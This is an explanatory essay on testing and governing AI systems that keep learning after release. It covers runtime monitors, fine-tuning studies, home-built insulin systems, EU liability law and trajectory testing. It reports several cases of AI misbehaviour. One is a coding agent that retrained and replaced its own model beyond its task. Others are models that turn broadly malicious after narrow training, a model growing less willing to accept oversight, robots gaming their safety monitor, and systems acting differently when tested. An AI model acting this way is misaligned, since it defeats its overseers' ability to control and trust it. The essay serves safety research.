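Engineers sometimes call a runtime monitor a shield when it replaces unsafe actions as well as blocking them. Before each action, the monitor predicts the result and substitutes a simple backup, such as braking, if the result would be unsafe.

The prediction has to ensure that the backup will still work at the next moment. Suppose the household robot chooses a new speed every 0.1 seconds and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. Near a staircase, it must be able to keep its chosen speed *v* for one step and then brake before it reaches the edge, a distance *d* away:

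0.1*v* + *v*²/2 ≤ *d*

The monitor allows up to 0.68 metres per second at 30 cm from the stairs and about 0.35 at 10 cm. If the robot proposes a higher speed, the monitor brakes. Every speed it accepts leaves enough room to stop, so it can always brake at the next step if the robot then proposes something unsafe. By repeating this reasoning for each step, engineers can prove that the robot will never drive over the edge, whatever its network has learned. The proof covers versions of the network that nobody has tested, so it is a strong answer to premise 3 for this hazard.

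The proof depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model of the robot and its surroundings. If wear halves the strength of the brakes, a robot moving at 0.68 metres per second needs 53 cm to stop, so it will fall down the stairs from a distance at which the monitor allowed that speed. If a rug hangs over the top step, the sensor may give the wrong position for the edge. A monitor could use a neural network to recognise the stairs better, but engineers would then have to verify a second network.

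*Certified Control* proposes a design in which the main controller supplies evidence with each action, such as laser measurements showing that the road ahead is clear, and a monitor only checks that evidence. Checking evidence takes much simpler software than finding it, so engineers can verify the monitor thoroughly, though the laser measurements still have to be right.

A monitor also can't recognise a hazard that nobody has described to it, such as a toy left where someone might trip. It can miss harm that builds up through many small actions, unless it tracks the total. A monitor that only blocks actions can't help when the robot does too little, for example when the robot has learned to stop warning its owner about a pan left on the stove.

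Learning can also make the robot depend on its monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions. If the robot proposes one such action a week, one will get through about every 19 years. But if the robot learns to rush towards the stairs and let the monitor brake, it may start to propose 20 a day, and one will get through about every 50 days, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

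The maker can discourage this by counting every intervention as a mistake by the robot during training. It also has to give the learning system a record of the action the robot actually took, because otherwise the robot may learn that rushing towards the stairs is a safe way to stop. A log of interventions gives the maker an early warning, since a robot whose monitor intervenes more often each week has probably learned something it shouldn't have, even if nobody has been hurt.

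## When users turn learning on themselves

Change control plans and runtime monitors assume that the maker decides what a product may learn. An owner can overrule the maker, as two characters do in a scene that James Cameron cut from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Sarah Connor and her young son John, hiding with a robot sent to protect them, ask whether it can learn. According to ScreenCrush's *The Most Important Scene in Terminator History Is a Deleted One*, it can, but only if somebody switches the chip in its head from read-only to write. With the robot's help, they open its skull and take out the chip. Sarah wants to destroy the chip because another Terminator once tried to kill her. John persuades her to let the robot learn, and they flip the switch, but nobody tests the result.

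The scene was in the script, co-writer William Wisher told Flickering Myth, and Cameron cut it to shorten the film. It is a good thought experiment about user-unlocked learning, in which a user turns on or carries out learning that the maker disabled or never tested.

### What the Connors knew

The Connors had some evidence that the robot was safe. It had just rescued them from the T-1000, a more advanced machine, and it answered their questions about how it worked. But all this evidence came from the locked version. They knew almost nothing about what the robot would be like after a few days of learning.

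They could have run a limited check by letting the robot learn for an hour, away from any weapons, and then asking it the same questions again. They could also have planned to switch the chip back at the first sign of trouble, but they could reach the chip only because the robot sat still and helped them. If learning had made it hostile, they would have lost that safeguard.

In the finished film, the robot picks up slang, learns to look for car keys before hot-wiring a car, and keeps protecting John. That outcome is only weak evidence that the decision was good. Suppose Sarah had thought it equally likely that the switch was harmless or that it carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. After one success, the chance that it was harmless rises only from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53%. Online reports from people who unlocked a robot at home without trouble are similarly weak evidence,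 especially if people with bad results are less willing to post.

It is better to judge the decision by comparing the options they had at the time. The Conversation describes their motive as getting a fighting chance against the T-1000. If the locked robot gave them a 20% chance of survival, and a learning robot would give them 40% but had a 10% chance of turning on them, learning gave them better odds, at 0.9 × 40% = 36%. For a family with a household robot, keeping it locked may just mean some untidy floors, so even a small chance of a dangerous robot isn't worth taking. The family would also be imposing that risk on visitors and small children, who have no say in it.

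### Four ways to change a product after sale

Users and outsiders can change a product's behaviour in several ways, and more is known about the results of some than of others. The table shows four of these ways for the household robot.

| Act | Example | What the maker has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Using a teaching function | The owner shows the robot which shelf the books belong on | The function and its limits |
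| Enabling a disabled function | The owner finds a hidden setting that lets the robot retrain itself every night | The robot with this setting off |
| Retraining open weights | The owner downloads the robot's published model, trains it on home videos and loads it back | The original model |
| Tampering by a third party | A former lodger secretly retrains the robot to unlock the door for him | The robot before the tampering |

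The Connors turned on a learning function that the maker had disabled. This may be no safer than retraining the robot, even though the maker wrote the learning code, because the maker may have disabled it after it failed in testing. The robot's force limits and emergency stop may also depend on how it moves with learning turned off.

Some cases fall between these acts. Several language model developers sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The developer has tested the service but can't have tested every model that customers make with it. Hostile users can also do harm through an ordinary teaching function without tampering, as some of Tay's users tried to do.

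### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

The best evidence about learning that users unlock comes from fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count one-off fine-tuning as continual learning, but both processes can change a model's weights using data its maker never chose. Researchers can also repeat fine-tuning many times and measure the results, which nobody has done with robots in homes.

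Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what happens when a user trains a model and means no harm. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights Meta had published. The training examples came from three widely used datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

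| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 went from about one seriously harmful answer in 330 to more than 50 in 330, although the training data was not meant to elicit them. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of its safety training, or that practice at being helpful may have made it less likely to refuse. Malware and fraud were among the topics where the models' safety weakened most, so a user who tested only other topics could have missed much of the damage.

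Mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. Adding 250 to 1,000 of them to Alpaca lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the original model's rate.

These models are long out of date, but studies from 2026 find the same kind of problem in newer ones, with less predictable results. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples with a language model's help and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small open models several times on each language, then tested all 357 models, including the originals, with 440 harmful requests.

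After training on the Portuguese examples, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet versions of this model trained in languages other than English generally became more cautious in English. An owner who trained the model in Portuguese and then ran a standard safety test in English could therefore conclude that the training had made it safer. In most cases, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but also with fewer harmless ones, so it may simply have become a worse model.

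Ordinary business data can have a large effect too. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training chat models on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking company's customer support cut their average rate of strong refusals on harmful requests from 42.6% to single digits, and that the damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions, and found that safety behaviour changed unpredictably, so testing the original model was a poor guide to the safety of versions built on it.

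Refusals are also only one kind of safe behaviour. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, measured whether a model withholds personal information when it should, for example when it writes an email for someone whose medical history it has stored. They trained two OpenAI models on 3,000 examples of sympathetic conversation or of customer support. Scores on a privacy test fell by 17% to 24%. A user who tested only for harmful tasks and general knowledge would have missed this, because scores on the harmful-task test changed by at most 2% and general knowledge stayed the same or improved.

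Goel and colleagues had already found a likely cause in a more controlled experiment that trained two versions of an office assistant on the same requests. One version asked permission before looking through emails and files, while the other used whatever seemed relevant. Both kinds of answer solved the user's problem without breaking a privacy rule in their own setting. The assistants that learned to ask kept almost all of their original privacy scores, while those that learned to use whatever seemed relevant lost 70% on average. Training on school maths problems did almost no damage, so fine-tuning doesn't always erode privacy. The harm came from a habit that suited one setting and spread to others, much as a household robot allowed to open every cupboard at home might do the same at a neighbour's house.

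### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data wasn't harmless in this case, but it was narrow, and few people would expect training on insecure code to change the advice a model gives to someone who says they're bored.

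Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 requests on each subject, with correct and incorrect answers to each. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which matters for users because a company is also more likely to miss subtle errors in its own records.

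Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model that also appears when it processes text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it behave badly, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better. On this account, training on bad advice teaches the model particular errors and also makes it more inclined to answer as a character who would give such advice.

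It is less clear how often ordinary users would run into this. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data instead of model-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site and got a more worrying result. Even the answers that readers had voted highest led to some broad misalignment, although the lowest-rated answers caused more.

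Other studies suggest that the effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more vulnerable. The models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the two newest of eight open models were the least susceptible, but newer models weren't consistently safer across the group.

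*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how deep the change goes. A few good examples appeared to reverse misalignment, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. The paper reports that once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This is a reason for caution about quick repairs, including the one found by Wang and colleagues, in which about 200 harmless examples restored a misaligned model.

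These results suggest that emergent misalignment is real but doesn't occur reliably, and that weaker refusals are the more likely problem for someone who trains a model on ordinary data. The best remedy so far is to stop training early, which suits one-off fine-tuning much better than continual learning. A robot that retrains itself every night has no set end to its training, so its owner would have to watch for trouble and switch the learning off.

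The owner would have to monitor the changed model because it exists only in the owner's home. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *SafeTune* that a company that fine-tunes a model is usually best placed to measure or repair the damage. Their software, which anyone can inspect for free, combines seven refusal tests with various repair methods. They warn that a high refusal rate doesn't prove a model is safe, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. A software company could run such tests before each release, but few families could, and the tests don't cover how hard a robot grips a glass.

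Users may not know that retraining has happened. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent, asked only to fix an application's wrong answers, retrained and replaced the model that both it and the application ran on.

### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have unlocked their insulin pumps, which are far more dangerous machines than chatbots, and the results so far are good. Their online community, #WeAreNotWaiting, began in 2013 because its members didn't want to wait for companies to automate the pumps. According to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, the community produced the OpenAPS project in 2015, followed by the phone apps AndroidAPS and Loop. The software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump's background dose, while the user still gives extra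 insulin when needed, such as before meals. Each user has to build and set up their own system, which no regulator has approved. Early users relied on older pumps with a security weakness that let a home computer send them commands, a function the manufacturer had never offered.

This software mostly applies fixed formulas to the latest glucose readings. But OpenAPS also includes a learning program called Autotune, which goes through past readings and doses and gradually adjusts the user's settings. By default, it can raise a setting to at most 20% above the value programmed into the pump or lower it to at most 30% below, so a background dose of 1 unit an hour stays between 0.7 and 1.2. Like the iLet, the system learns only a few numbers, but with OpenAPS the user can read them and change them back.

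The community tested its software in stages, with no independent body checking the work. The developers published their code and safety rules, and volunteers ran new versions on themselves before a general release. This is a form of gated updating, although each user can still combine the software with a different pump, sensor and settings. AndroidAPS makes new users complete a series of objectives. It only recommends doses at first and unlocks automatic dosing later. If the controller fails, its last temporary instruction expires and the pump returns to its ordinary programmed dose.

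In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against using diabetes devices that it hadn't authorised for use together. It had received a report of a patient whose unauthorised software turned a sensor's signal into glucose values that were too high. In response, an automated dosing system gave too much insulin, and the patient needed medical treatment. The accident shows how parts that work separately can be dangerous in a combination nobody has tested, though one report can't show how often such accidents happen, and nothing suggests that learning caused this one.

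Early evidence of benefit was weak for a different reason. People who build their own medical device are unusually motivated. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 people aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using Loop. Their time in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73%, or by nearly an hour and a half a day. But the study had no comparison group, and the participants already had good glucose control, with an average glycated haemoglobin of 6.8%. A randomised trial of AndroidAPS had 20 participants, who used it for four weeks. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, wrote that its results were similar to those of commercial systems and raised no safety concerns.

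The best evidence comes from CREATE, a 24-week randomised trial at four sites in New Zealand. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in 2022. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the trial tested an open-source system, of the type people build at home, against a pump and glucose sensor that didn't adjust doses automatically. Of 97 children and adults, 44 used the open-source system, and the share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. In the other group, it fell from 58% to 55%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

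The trial tested a modified AndroidAPS 2.8 with the OpenAPS 0.7.0 algorithm, a particular glucose sensor and a pump that was not yet on sale. By premise 1 of the argument for locking, it is direct evidence only about that combination. Someone who installs a later release on another pump is relying on their setup being similar to the one tested. The trial also can't separate the benefit of software that adjusts its own settings from the benefit of automating doses at all, which is a much larger change.

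The study also could not rule out rare accidents, because 44 people over 24 weeks make about 20 person-years of use. With no severe episodes in that time, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 15 per 100 person-years, and some ordinary treatments have lower rates than that.

Even so, these users had better reasons for their decision than the Connors did. They could see the effect of a dose within hours, the software kept its adjustments within fixed limits, and thousands of people ran much the same code, so one person's bad experience could warn the rest. Most also took the risk themselves, though parents took it for their children. None of this holds for a household robot that retrains billions of weights on one family's data.

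The risk of unlocking also has to be weighed against the user's alternatives. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* reports that China has approved no commercial automated systems, so patients there who want automation have to use home-built ones. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil for *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life* and found that their average glycated haemoglobin had fallen from 7.3% to 6.5%. A survey of current users can miss those who gave up after a bad experience. But for someone whose only alternative is adjusting doses by hand day and night, unlocking may be a reasonable risk even on imperfect evidence.

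### Who answers for harm

If a changed product hurts someone, either the maker or the person who changed it may be legally responsible. In the EU, the AI Act sets out who must meet the safety requirements, and the Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay compensation.

Article 25 of the AI Act can move the provider's duties to whoever changes a high-risk system. Suppose a company buys a hiring program and retrains it on company records in a way that the original assessment didn't foresee. If that counts as a substantial modification, the company becomes the provider and has to show that the retrained program meets the Act's requirements. A company also becomes the provider if it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it generally has to cooperate and supply the information that the new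 provider needs, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 25 will apply only from the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations uses far less. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training of this size weakened refusals, so computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a change has removed.

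Article 25 would probably not apply to a family that unlocks its own robot either. The Act mainly regulates businesses and public bodies. It exempts people from the duties of deployers (those who use an AI system under their own authority) when the use is purely personal.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other damage from a defective product even if they weren't negligent. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

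Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates still under their control. This makes it hard for a manufacturer that supplied a robot's teaching function to blame the robot's later experience.

The maker's liability is less clear when an owner enables a disabled function. The maker would argue that the change was outside its control. The directive also takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, so the injured person could answer that the maker left working learning code behind a simple switch and should have foreseen that owners would find it. A court might treat a hidden menu option differently from a function that the owner could reach only by opening the robot and replacing a chip. No court has yet decided such a case under the new directive.

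A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as a manufacturer. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safety training too much. The firm could be liable if its version caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt, which would normally protect the volunteers who write AndroidAPS. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects the software causes.

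The maker doesn't escape liability just because a third party's tampering contributed to the harm. If the former lodger got in through a security hole that made the robot defective, the injured person can still claim the full amount from the maker, who may then try to recover the money from the lodger.

A partner at the law firm Trilegal, writing in the Indian newspaper Mint, wants to shift more of the liability to users. He compares AI developers to electricity companies, which are responsible only up to the meter, while households are responsible for their own wiring. Under his proposal, businesses that use continually learning models would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took.

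This would give the strongest incentive to be careful to the people Seth and colleagues consider best placed to test a changed model. But the columnist's condition is that developers first build safeguards that survive further learning, and the fine-tuning studies suggest that they don't yet know how to do this reliably. The comparison with electricity also fails, because ordinary use of a learning model can weaken its refusals, while a household can't damage the power company's safety equipment by using a lamp normally.

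Neither EU law fully covers private owners. Suppose a father enables nightly learning on the household robot, and the robot breaks a visitor's wrist. He isn't a manufacturer under the directive, because he didn't modify the robot in the course of a business. The visitor can claim from the maker if the robot was defective, or from the father under national law, which in many countries means proving that he was careless. A court would then consider what he knew about the robot and what he could have checked, and months of trouble-free use would not settle whether he had been careful.

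## How to test a system that will change

The father who let his household robot retrain itself knew only what it had done in his own home so far. Its maker could learn more by running copies of the robot through many possible histories before selling it. This would test the robot's behavioural trajectory, the way its abilities and tendencies change during use. A trajectory test estimates how the robot will behave after six months in a certain kind of home and how often robots in such homes become dangerous, whereas a test of one version shows how the robot behaves on the day of the test.

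The two kinds of test can give different results. Most models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did extremely well on single questions, yet many drifted from their goals under the pressure of a long context. The paper recommends running long simulations before deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues develop this idea for systems that learn. Their position paper offers arguments and a research plan but no experiments.

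### From internal state to behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues start from a system's internal state (its context, stored notes and weights). After each interaction, an update rule, here called *U*, turns the old state into a new one. The result depends on the input *x*, the system's output *y* and the feedback *r*:

new state = *U*(old state, *x*, *y*, *r*)

Two robots that leave the factory in the same state soon differ, because they meet different people. Each robot also influences its own later inputs, since people react to what it does.

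The system's state is too large to judge directly, and most of its numbers can't be interpreted on their own. Evaluators would therefore measure a behavioural profile, a much shorter description of the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). For a care robot, understanding slurred speech is a capability, and telling a nurse about a missed dose is a propensity. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life histories.

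The profile leaves out specific facts, such as a door code the robot has memorised, and permissions, such as access to the medicine cabinet. Either could matter in an accident, so a good profile doesn't prove a robot is safe in a particular home.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a sandbox to map the profiles a system can reach and the probability of each. They also propose a predictive monitor that would use an individual system's history to forecast how it will change.

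### A care robot in 300 simulated homes

Suppose a care robot reminds residents to take their medicine and messages a nurse when someone refuses a dose. At release, it reports 95% of refusals. It learns from people's reactions, and some residents scold it for telling the nurse.

The evaluators build a sandbox of 300 simulated homes. They script what happens in some homes, including one where a relative tries to teach the robot to keep quiet. In others, simulated residents and nurses react to what the robot does, or the robot chooses which room to check next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, the simulated people or the robot's own review of its day.

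Each robot spends six simulated months in its home. At the end of every month, the evaluators switch off its learning, test it on 200 refused doses and other tasks, and switch learning on again. If learning stayed on during the tests, the robot could learn from them. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan gives the same warning about repeated evaluations, especially when their results feed back into training.

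Suppose the robots in 200 homes with easy-going residents keep reporting more than 90% of refusals, but 12 of the 100 robots in homes where the resident objects end up reporting fewer than half. If a fifth of real customers object, about 2.4% of robots would fail this way, or 240 in a fleet of ten thousand. A test at release would have missed this, because the robots were then reporting 95% of refusals.

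If none of the 300 robots had gone wrong, the true share of robots that go wrong could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, even if the simulated homes matched real ones perfectly.

The same runs can train the monitor. Each month in each home provides one example, which includes the robot's state at the start, what happened during the month, and the profile at the end. That gives 1,800 examples. The monitor could then read the state of a robot in a real home and estimate, for example, a 30% chance that it will report fewer than 80% of refusals next month. The maker could pause the robot's learning before any decline. The forecasts also have to be calibrated, so about 30% of the robots with a 30% warning should go on to decline.

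Nobody appears to have run such a test on a care robot, but researchers have built some of the parts needed for one. The simulator in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) generates weeks to months of sessions with users whose preferences change. It keeps its own record of what there is to remember before and after each session, so evaluators can check an agent's memory against it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives learning systems ordered series of problems in changing conditions, but it rewards improvement and doesn't measure safety.

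In the closest safety experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave household agents notes from harmless tasks and tested the agents every 20 steps. The share of harmful instructions the agents carried out rose sharply near the start and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. If care robots drifted the same way, monthly tests would find most of the damage late, so the maker should test most often in the first days.

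Forecasting is at an earlier stage. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict how often a model would give unsafe answers after training on ordinary instructions. The rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast was 52.1%, which correctly predicted an increase but made it nearly three times too large. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a monitor that detected 94.7% of an agent's rule violations, with 3.7 steps of warning. The monitor predicts whether a series of actions within one task will lead to a violation, for example when an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary, but it does not predict what the agent will learn.

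### Why a forecast can fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that some learning systems may be as hard to forecast as the weather, because tiny differences grow until they determine the outcome. Feedback between a system and its users can cause this growth.

Suppose the nurse thanks the care robot while its reports are reliable but ignores them once they become patchy, so that the robot's only feedback is the resident's complaints. The turning point is a reporting rate of 70%, and the gap between the robot's rate and 70% doubles every month. A robot that reports 71% of refusals in January reaches 72% in February, 74% in March and 100% by June. One that starts at 69% falls to 38% by June and 6% by July.

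In January, the evaluators can't tell these two robots apart using the monthly test. With 200 refused doses, a result near 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Using 800 doses would halve the margin, but because the gap between the robots doubles every month, this would extend the useful forecast by only one month.

The example also has two end points, which mathematicians call attractors. If every simulated home keeps the robot above 70%, testers will never see the lower one in the sandbox. No number of good runs can therefore prove that there is no dangerous end point. An attacker could look for one, and the robot might stay there after the attack ended.

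Users can also make a system more stable. For example, a nurse who phones whenever the reports stop would push the reporting rate back up. The sandbox therefore needs simulated people who react realistically. Their realism is hard to verify before any such robot has lived with real people. A capable system might also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

Developers could make a system easier to forecast by choosing how it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that shrink differences between states, limits on how much experience a system may accumulate, and circuit breakers that pause or undo learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. The leak in the tray-carrying robot's gain is a simple rule of the first type, though it also made the robot forget what it hadn't recently needed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that developers would be free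 to ignore this advice.

### Objections to trajectory testing

One objection is that every general-purpose system that learns may have sensitive dynamics and several attractors, in which case no design can avoid the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that only experiments can settle whether this is true. Their answer is incomplete because, by their own argument, an experiment can reveal such behaviour but can't rule it out. Experiments could still measure how far ahead forecasts remain accurate, which a maker needs to know when deciding how often to test.

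Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep existing safeguards, such as filters on a model's output, but unlike some others, they don't think these are enough. They expect the filters to miss newly learned abilities or to catch them too late. A filter for insults, for example, wouldn't detect that the care robot had stopped messaging the nurse.

Evaluators already attack models and retrain them to find out what they might do, so trajectory testing could also be seen as a new name for current practice. The reply is that these tests leave out information about how and where a system will be used. This is a fair point about the care robot, whose danger depended on the kind of resident it lived with.

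A related objection is that users can already build new agents around a language model, so nobody can test every agent in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree and see their method as part of the solution. They also reject the older approach of running every test after every learning step. That approach works for a program that learns a few well-defined tasks, but a general system that learns separately from each user would need far too many tests.

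### Driving software after seven updates

Some experiments now follow a system through successive updates. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two neural networks that plan a car's path, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, seven times each on recordings of real driving. Each round covered a different group of situations, such as following another car or waiting for pedestrians. They then compared the final version of each network with the version they had treated as deployed.

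The comparison used 56 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. To pass, the car had to make progress without causing a collision, leaving the drivable area or breaking the rules on driving direction. The deployed PlanTF passed 32 drives and the deployed Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many of these passes became failures in the final version of each planner, and how many failures became passes.

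| How the researchers updated the planner | PlanTF: newly failed / newly passed | Diffusion Planner: newly failed / newly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained all weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Froze the original weights and trained small added modules | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Added modules, with practice on earlier examples | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Added modules, with limits on changes that affect earlier groups | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

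No method measurably improved on the deployed planner in simulated driving across 24 series of updates. On a larger set of drives, every final version that Li and colleagues tested scored lower than the deployed one. The table's last two rows therefore probably make the Diffusion Planner's results look slightly too good.

The order of the updates mattered too. When the Diffusion Planner learned with added modules and no practice on earlier examples, its driving score fell from 0.82 to 0.32 in one order and only to 0.78 in the reverse order. Two care robots could likewise end up different if they had the same experiences in a different order. A sandbox should therefore vary the order of experiences as well as their content.

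Some common measures did not detect the damage. The final PlanTF planner drove worse in simulation than the deployed one in all 12 series, but in 6 of them its paths were closer to those of the recorded drivers. A standard measure of forgetting also showed no detectable change in PlanTF. It compares the final version with the version that had just learned each group, and most of the loss had already happened by the time the group was learned.

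The drives were simulated, and the researchers retrained the planners between them, so no car learned on the road. The researchers also trained the "deployed" version of PlanTF themselves.

### Triggers for retesting

A maker can't test every version, so it needs a rule for when to test again. The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests retesting automatically when a system drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested. It also suggests that evaluators state how long their results remain valid.

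A trigger based on behaviour has to allow for chance. Suppose the care robot hasn't changed and still reports 95% of refusals. If the maker tests it twice, with 200 doses each time, the two results will differ by at least two percentage points about 40% of the time. A two-point trigger would cause many unnecessary tests.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a way to set the threshold. The method first compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure the noise. It then trains copies of the model on known amounts of harmful advice to find the smallest change the test can detect. When the test finds no difference, the result includes how large a change it could have missed. In experiments on two small open models, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

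A single overall score is a poor trigger. In an early trial, Kaplan's average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although the model had become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. The care robot's maker would need a separate threshold for reporting refusals, because in an average, better conversation could hide the decline.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. One of Kaplan's models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse after training on data that was 75% harmful than after training on correct advice, and they looked worse only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a triggered test that uses only the default setting could miss a change that their users would see.

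Retesting has also found changes in a commercial product. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. However, somebody had to decide to run the second test. A trigger that automatically starts a retest when a system learns in use has not yet been shown to work on a product of this kind.

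Triggers work best for gradual changes in something the maker measures. They can miss a sudden change between two tests, such as the customer-service agent's refund habit. Makers could test more often if tests were cheaper. Chan suggests checking that a system behaves consistently when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a driverless car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and this check still works after the laws change. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied this kind of check to continual learning and that it probably wouldn't be enough alone.

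### Logs of what a system learned

A log records each change, when it happened and which experience led to it. After an accident, investigators could use it to reconstruct the version that was running and look for the change that caused the harm. Anthropic's commercial memory service for agents already keeps such a log for written notes.

But a list of changes doesn't show their effects. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a memory store can change without any lasting change in behaviour. It is more dangerous that notes that each look harmless can make an agent less safe, as Zhao and colleagues found. When a network's weights change, a log can list the training data and the numbers that changed, but it can't show in plain words what the network learned.

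A log is more useful if the system tests each lesson before storing it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. If an agent finds a new way to reach a destination, for example, the method looks for an alternative that would get the same score but behaves differently, runs both from the same starting point, and uses a language model to judge which is less safe. It then writes a receipt with the agent's earlier state, both options and the results, so that the operator can undo the change.

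A task score can hide harm. In one simulated world, four programs reached the goal in five steps and earned the same reward, but two of them disturbed sushi they should have left alone. The original check measured only the reward and the number of steps, so it gave all four programs the same result.

Duan and colleagues put 464 starting programs through ten rounds of updates in such worlds. Safety got worse at some point in 30.39% of cases with the original check, and in 0.43% (two cases) with DoppelVet. The benefit was much smaller for customer-service agents, whose rule violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. The simulated worlds are simple enough for DoppelVet to search through the possible programs, but a robot in a home has far more ways to do harm. If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative, it makes no judgement and leaves the agent unchanged, so the agent may miss a useful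 lesson.

### Separating fixed parts from learning parts

The Oxford Martin essay also suggests putting safety behaviour in a fixed part of the system and letting another part learn. This would prevent new learning from overwriting safety rules. The iLet insulin pump works this way. Its dosing rules stay fixed while it learns a few numbers for each wearer.

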